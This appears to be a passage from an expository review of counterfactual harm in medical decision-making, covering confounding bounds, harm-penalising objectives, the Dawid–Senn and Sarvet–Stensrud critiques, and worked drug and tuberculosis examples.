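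Defenders reply that the doctors nearly always answer yes. An analyst who still assumes unconfoundedness reports a harm limit of 6% for this drug, the lowest that any Λ allows. Duarte objects to treating an assumption as simply defensible or not, because it is more useful to ask how far it can fail. Where researchers have had outside evidence, as in Oregon and the Women's Health Initiative, it has counted against Λ = 1. Setting no limit on Λ is also unhelpful, because the assumption-free bound is 38% for this drug and would rule out almost any treatment that often fails.

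The defenders are right that every analysis of observational data makes an assumption about Λ. A trial or an instrument can show that Λ is at least some amount, which is enough to show that a treatment isn't guaranteed to meet a harm budget. But certifying that it meets the budget requires an upper limit on Λ, which analysts can base only on benchmarks and their knowledge of how people came to be treated.

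Analysts also have a reason to choose Λ before they see which policies it permits. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues with a true Λ of about 4.5, the policy that maximises the guaranteed gain had the best actual outcomes when the analyst assumed a Λ of about 2.7. Choosing Λ for good average results would therefore have given a value too low to guarantee a limit on harm.

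## Whether worst-case individual harm should govern decisions

Even if an analyst knew the success rates with and without a treatment exactly, leaving no dispute about Λ, a doctor would still have to decide whether possible harm to some patients can outweigh a better average outcome. Some researchers say it can and have built decision rules around the harm rate. Others say the harm rate should play no part in choosing treatments.

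### Deaths with different causes

Researchers who count harm separately start from the maxim "first, do no harm", which they take to mean that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says others have read it this way since at least 2009. Ben-Michael and colleagues introduce the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it onto a side track and kill one. A driver who refuses to steer cares about what causes the deaths as well as how many there are.

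Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a medical example in *Counterfactual harm*. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is 80% with either treatment, but the first harms nobody. The second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment. Richens et al. write that doctors systematically favour the first treatment.

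In both cases, a trial would find that 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with it, so the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 20%. The doctors' preference therefore depends on knowing how each treatment works.

Mueller and Pearl take the patient's point of view. In their example, a drug relieves pain, and 10% of patients die in both arms of its trial. These death rates fit a drug that affects nobody's survival, but also one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. They argue that everyone would consider the first drug safe, while the second would scare away patients who can bear the pain and attract some desperate enough to risk death for a chance of recovery.

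### An objective that penalises harm

Richens and colleagues propose that a decision-maker maximise

average outcome − λ · (average loss compared with a default action).

The default is often no treatment. The number λ, which is unrelated to the confounding limit Λ, measures how averse to harm the decision-maker is. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average loss is the harm rate, and one person harmed counts as much as 1 + λ people helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues express the same aversion through unequal weights.

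Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In one example, Alice's AI assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever it returns. An assistant that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, although Alice can only gain from it. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant cancels the investment, giving up an expected $100 for a certain $80. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return. In this example, the pairing of Alice's returns with and without the trade is known, because the trade adds $10 to the return she would have had anyway.

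Richens and colleagues also prove that any objective without a harm term, meaning one that depends only on people's characteristics, the action and the outcome, can permit needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if it does more harm than another whose average result is at least as good. If people's preferences depend at least partly on the outcome, there is some change in how the actions work after which the objective permits such an action. Retraining on new data does not prevent this.

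With the two treatments above, an analyst could penalise deaths after the second more heavily, and a computer would then choose the first. If the treatments swapped mechanisms, so that the first cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, the computer would still choose the first, because recovery would still be 80% with both.

But no trial could detect the swap either. A computer with a harm term would need that information from another source, and Richens and colleagues assume that it has the full causal model, including how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are paired. The theorem shows what a decision-maker loses by ignoring this pairing, but it doesn't supply the pairing, and without it the decision-maker can only bound the harm.

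They try the objective on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had estimated from randomised trials. It predicts the reduction in a patient's symptoms, y, from the daily dose a:

y = θ1 · a + θ2 · f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve, θ1 and θ2 vary at random, and ε is the remaining variation. With λ = 0, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, it is 17.3 mg. Close to the best dose, each extra milligram brings little more relief but much more harm. A slightly lower dose halves the harm and gives up 0.2% of the benefit, and a lower one still removes 90% of the harm and gives up 2%.

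The 90% is a share of a small amount. With λ = 100 the objective still prefers 17.3 mg to no drug, so the average loss at that dose can be at most 1% of the average improvement. The result also assumes that a patient has the same ε at every dose, which the trials cannot confirm. Under this assumption, ε cancels in the difference between a patient's outcomes at two doses. If part of ε changed with the dose, the same trial results would be consistent with more harm.

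### Objections to a quantity nobody can check

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice. They defend traditional statistical decision theory, in which the doctor predicts the patient's outcome under each treatment and chooses the treatment with the best expected result. The doctor can give only one of the treatments, so the calculation doesn't use the joint distribution of the patient's outcomes under all of them.

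Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a definition of harm that fits this view. A treatment does "interventionist" harm if it worsens the expected outcome of people with the same relevant characteristics. They say they promote neither this definition nor the counterfactual one, but most of their objections are to the counterfactual one.

They point out that a doctor who withholds a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does a doctor who gives it to a patient it would save. Weighing these lives unequally means treating the drug as something the doctor does and its absence as something that merely happens. A rule that maximises survival subject to a limit on harm will generally let more people die than a rule without the limit. In the earlier example with four patient groups, a 5% limit on harm gives up nearly 9 good outcomes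 per 100 people.

Supporters of the limit can accept this drawback because they do not consider the deaths equivalent. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that patients almost never learn whether they were the type that treatment would harm. Anyone can count deaths, but nobody can check afterward whether a harm-averse policy prevented the harm it was meant to prevent. Individual patients may still care about harm in this sense, but a regulator who adopts it imposes an unverifiable belief on everyone else.

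They also question whether doctors follow the maxim in its counterfactual form. A doctor who chooses either of two treatments that did equally well in trials meets the standard of care, although each may harm some patients who would have done well on the other. American malpractice law does seem to use a counterfactual test, whether the patient would have been well "but for" the doctor's action. But a court that requires certainty can find this only when such patients always do well without the treatment and always do badly with it, and the success rates with and without it are enough to show that.

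Mueller and Pearl replied that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies", and compared its role to that of imaginary numbers in mathematics. Their evidence was the drug that raises men's average survival but, according to a trial and a survey together, kills 21% of them. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* finds the same danger by grouping men according to whether they would take the drug if left to choose. The drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among the 30% who would avoid it, and raises it from zero to 70% among the 70% who would take it. If a doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows his choice, 70% of the men survive, compared with 49% if all of them are given the drug.

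The rejoinder proves that this agreement is general. Trial and survey data from the same population together prove harm only when they show that the treatment worsens the average outcome among those who would choose it or among those who would not. Both camps can therefore detect any harm that such data prove. They disagree when a treatment improves a group's average outcome but the doctor cannot tell which patients it would harm.

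### A patient who cannot say what he would choose

Suppose one of Mueller and Pearl's men arrives unconscious. The doctor knows the harm rate exactly, so the dispute is not about bounds. For every 100 such men:

| | Give the drug | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 49 | 21 |
| Die because of the drug | 21 | 0 |
| Die although the drug would have saved them | 0 | 49 |
| Die either way | 30 | 30 |

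Dawid and Senn's rule favors the drug because 49 men survive with it and 21 survive without it. A rule that counts each death caused by the drug three times as much as each life it saves gives the drug a score of 49 − 3 × 21 = −14. Doctors following that rule would withhold the drug, and 28 more men would die. The same happens with any weight above 2.33.

The two rules use the same facts and probabilities, and they differ because one assumes that a death the drug causes is worse than a death it would have prevented. Mueller and Pearl's pain drug example isolates this premise even better. In both versions, a patient who cannot find out his type has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug. If he cares only about survival and pain, he should take it in either case. If the second version frightens him, he must mind being killed by a drug more than dying of the disease. Some people do,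 and no calculation shows that they are wrong, but this is a preference about the cause of death, not an additional risk.

The premise also requires a default option against which to count harm. If the drug were already standard care, stopping it would kill 49 of the 100 men and save 21, so weighting harm threefold would favor continuing it. The same rule therefore favors withholding the drug when it is new and keeping it when it is standard, even though the two options and their results are identical. Supporters can answer that doctors have a special duty not to make a patient worse off than standard care would, but that answer relies on ethics and custom and cannot be derived from the harm rate.

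### Harm compared with what

Philosophers have long known that comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can give odd answers about harm. Suppose a nurse gives a fatal overdose minutes before a colleague would have given the same one. The patient would have died anyway, so by this comparison the nurse did no harm, and the harm rate excludes the patient as never well. Richens and colleagues argue that a careful causal analysis resolves such cases because it can trace harm along particular paths from action to outcome.

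Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a rival definition in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) and an earlier conference paper. In the simplest settings, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of well-being and another available action would have left them better off. The default is an outcome instead of an action, which changes the conclusion about the unconscious man. If the default level is survival, giving the drug harms 21 men in 100 and withholding it harms 49, so a duty to do the least harm favours the drug.

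Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions, is too hard to compute for all but simple models, and could not handle their continuous range of doses. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern see Mueller and Pearl's rule as a generalisation of the one that Dawid and Senn defend, since weighting harm and benefit equally gives the standard rule. They add that the whole debate concerns harm to a single individual and neglects how harm falls on groups.

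### Three treatments in a circle

With more than two treatments, comparing them pair by pair can fail altogether. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example about latent tuberculosis with six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Possible results |
|---|---|
| None | death (1) for one sixth of patients, latent infection (4) for five sixths |
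| Strong antibiotics | extensively drug-resistant infection (2) for half, cure with side effects (5) for half |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant infection (3) for five sixths, full cure (6) for one sixth |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between one half and two thirds of patients and harm the rest. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also help between one half and two thirds and harm the rest. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who compared averages would have no reason to switch.

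Sawant and Stensrud's example leads in a circle because the harm rate counts how many people are harmed but not how badly, and because the comparison changes at each step. Measuring both antibiotics against no treatment removes the circle, since strong antibiotics then harm at most half of patients and weak ones at least two thirds. The circle also cannot occur with a yes-or-no outcome, because a rule that weighs harm at least as heavily as benefit never switches to a treatment with a lower success rate, so a series of real improvements cannot lead back to the start. The example is a serious problem for rules that update the standard of care one trial at a time, but a much smaller one for a harm budget with a fixed reference.

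### When worst-case limits withhold good drugs

Even people who accept the ethical premise may object to assuming the worst about how patients' outcomes with and without treatment are paired. The trial of the sepsis drug Xigris, which cut deaths from 31% to 25%, is consistent with any harm rate up to 25%, so a harm budget of 10% would have ruled the drug out. The same budget would rule out a drug that cut deaths from 31% to 11%, because its worst-case harm rate would be 11%, even though it would save at least 20 of every 100 patients.

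The worst case here assumes that every patient who died on the new drug would have lived without it, an extreme pairing of the kind Wu and colleagues object to. If the two outcomes are not negatively correlated, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.69 × 0.11, or 7.6%, and the drug passes. The loss from being cautious also varies, and it was small in the simulations by Wu, Jiang and Luo.

The withdrawal of Xigris in 2011 does not support such caution, because Dawid and Senn's rule would also reject a drug without a survival benefit. A harm rate based on survival also would not have fully covered the drug's known side effect, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in serious bleeding. It would count patients who bled to death and would otherwise have lived, but not patients who survived the bleeding with lasting damage.

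To include such patients, the analyst could calculate a second harm rate that counts the absence of serious bleeding as the good outcome. If the 1.5-point difference is right, that rate is at least 1.5%, whatever the pairing. Alternatively, the analyst could put death, survival after a serious bleed and survival without one on a single scale. The harm rate would then count a bleed and a death alike, so the analyst would also need to weigh the size of each loss, as Richens and colleagues do. The traditional approach also needs these weights, but it doesn't require the pairing. If a serious bleed is a fifth as bad as a death, the drug's average gain falls from 6 points to 5.7.

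### Between the best and the worst case

A doctor who gives harm extra weight does not have to assume the highest possible harm rate. Sarvet and Stensrud list several ways to act when the harm rate is known only to lie within a range, and they warn that these can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data.

Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 30% to 18%, and a doctor weighs one patient killed by the drug as heavily as two patients saved. The harm rate h, the share of patients the drug kills, lies between 0 and 18%. The drug saves 12% + h of patients, so the score for treating, in percentage points, is (12 + h) − 2h = 12 − h.

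| How the doctor deals with the unknown h | Score for treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the lowest, 0% | +12 | treat |
| Treat every value as equally likely (average 9%) | +3 | treat |
| Assume the two outcomes are independent (12.6%) | −0.6 | withhold |
| Assume the highest, 18% | −6 | withhold |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | could lose 6 by treating, 12 by withholding | treat |

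The optimistic rule in the first row matches Dawid and Senn's choice whenever a treatment improves a group's average and costs nothing, because the lowest possible harm rate is then zero. They would not call their choice optimistic, since they make no guess about h and give it no extra weight. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed putting a chosen weight on the best case and the rest on the worst. Under his rule, the doctor in this example would treat if the weight on the best case exceeded one third.

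Sarvet and Stensrud count the choice among these rules as one more subjective decision that the traditional approach avoids. They are right, and the example shows how much that choice can affect the treatment decision. A limit on ρ is better in one respect, because doctors can debate it using what they know of the disease. Hurwicz's weight and the assumption that every value is equally likely reflect only the doctor's attitude or ignorance.

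Scauda and colleagues leave the question about the individual man open and turn to the policy maker, who can rarely avoid all harm but can choose whom to treat first. Mueller and Pearl's drug has the same average benefit for men and women but harms some men and no women. If there are too few doses for everyone, Scauda and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that women should get them first. Using harm to break such a tie does not lower average survival, so even someone who gives the harm rate no weight against survival has no reason to object.
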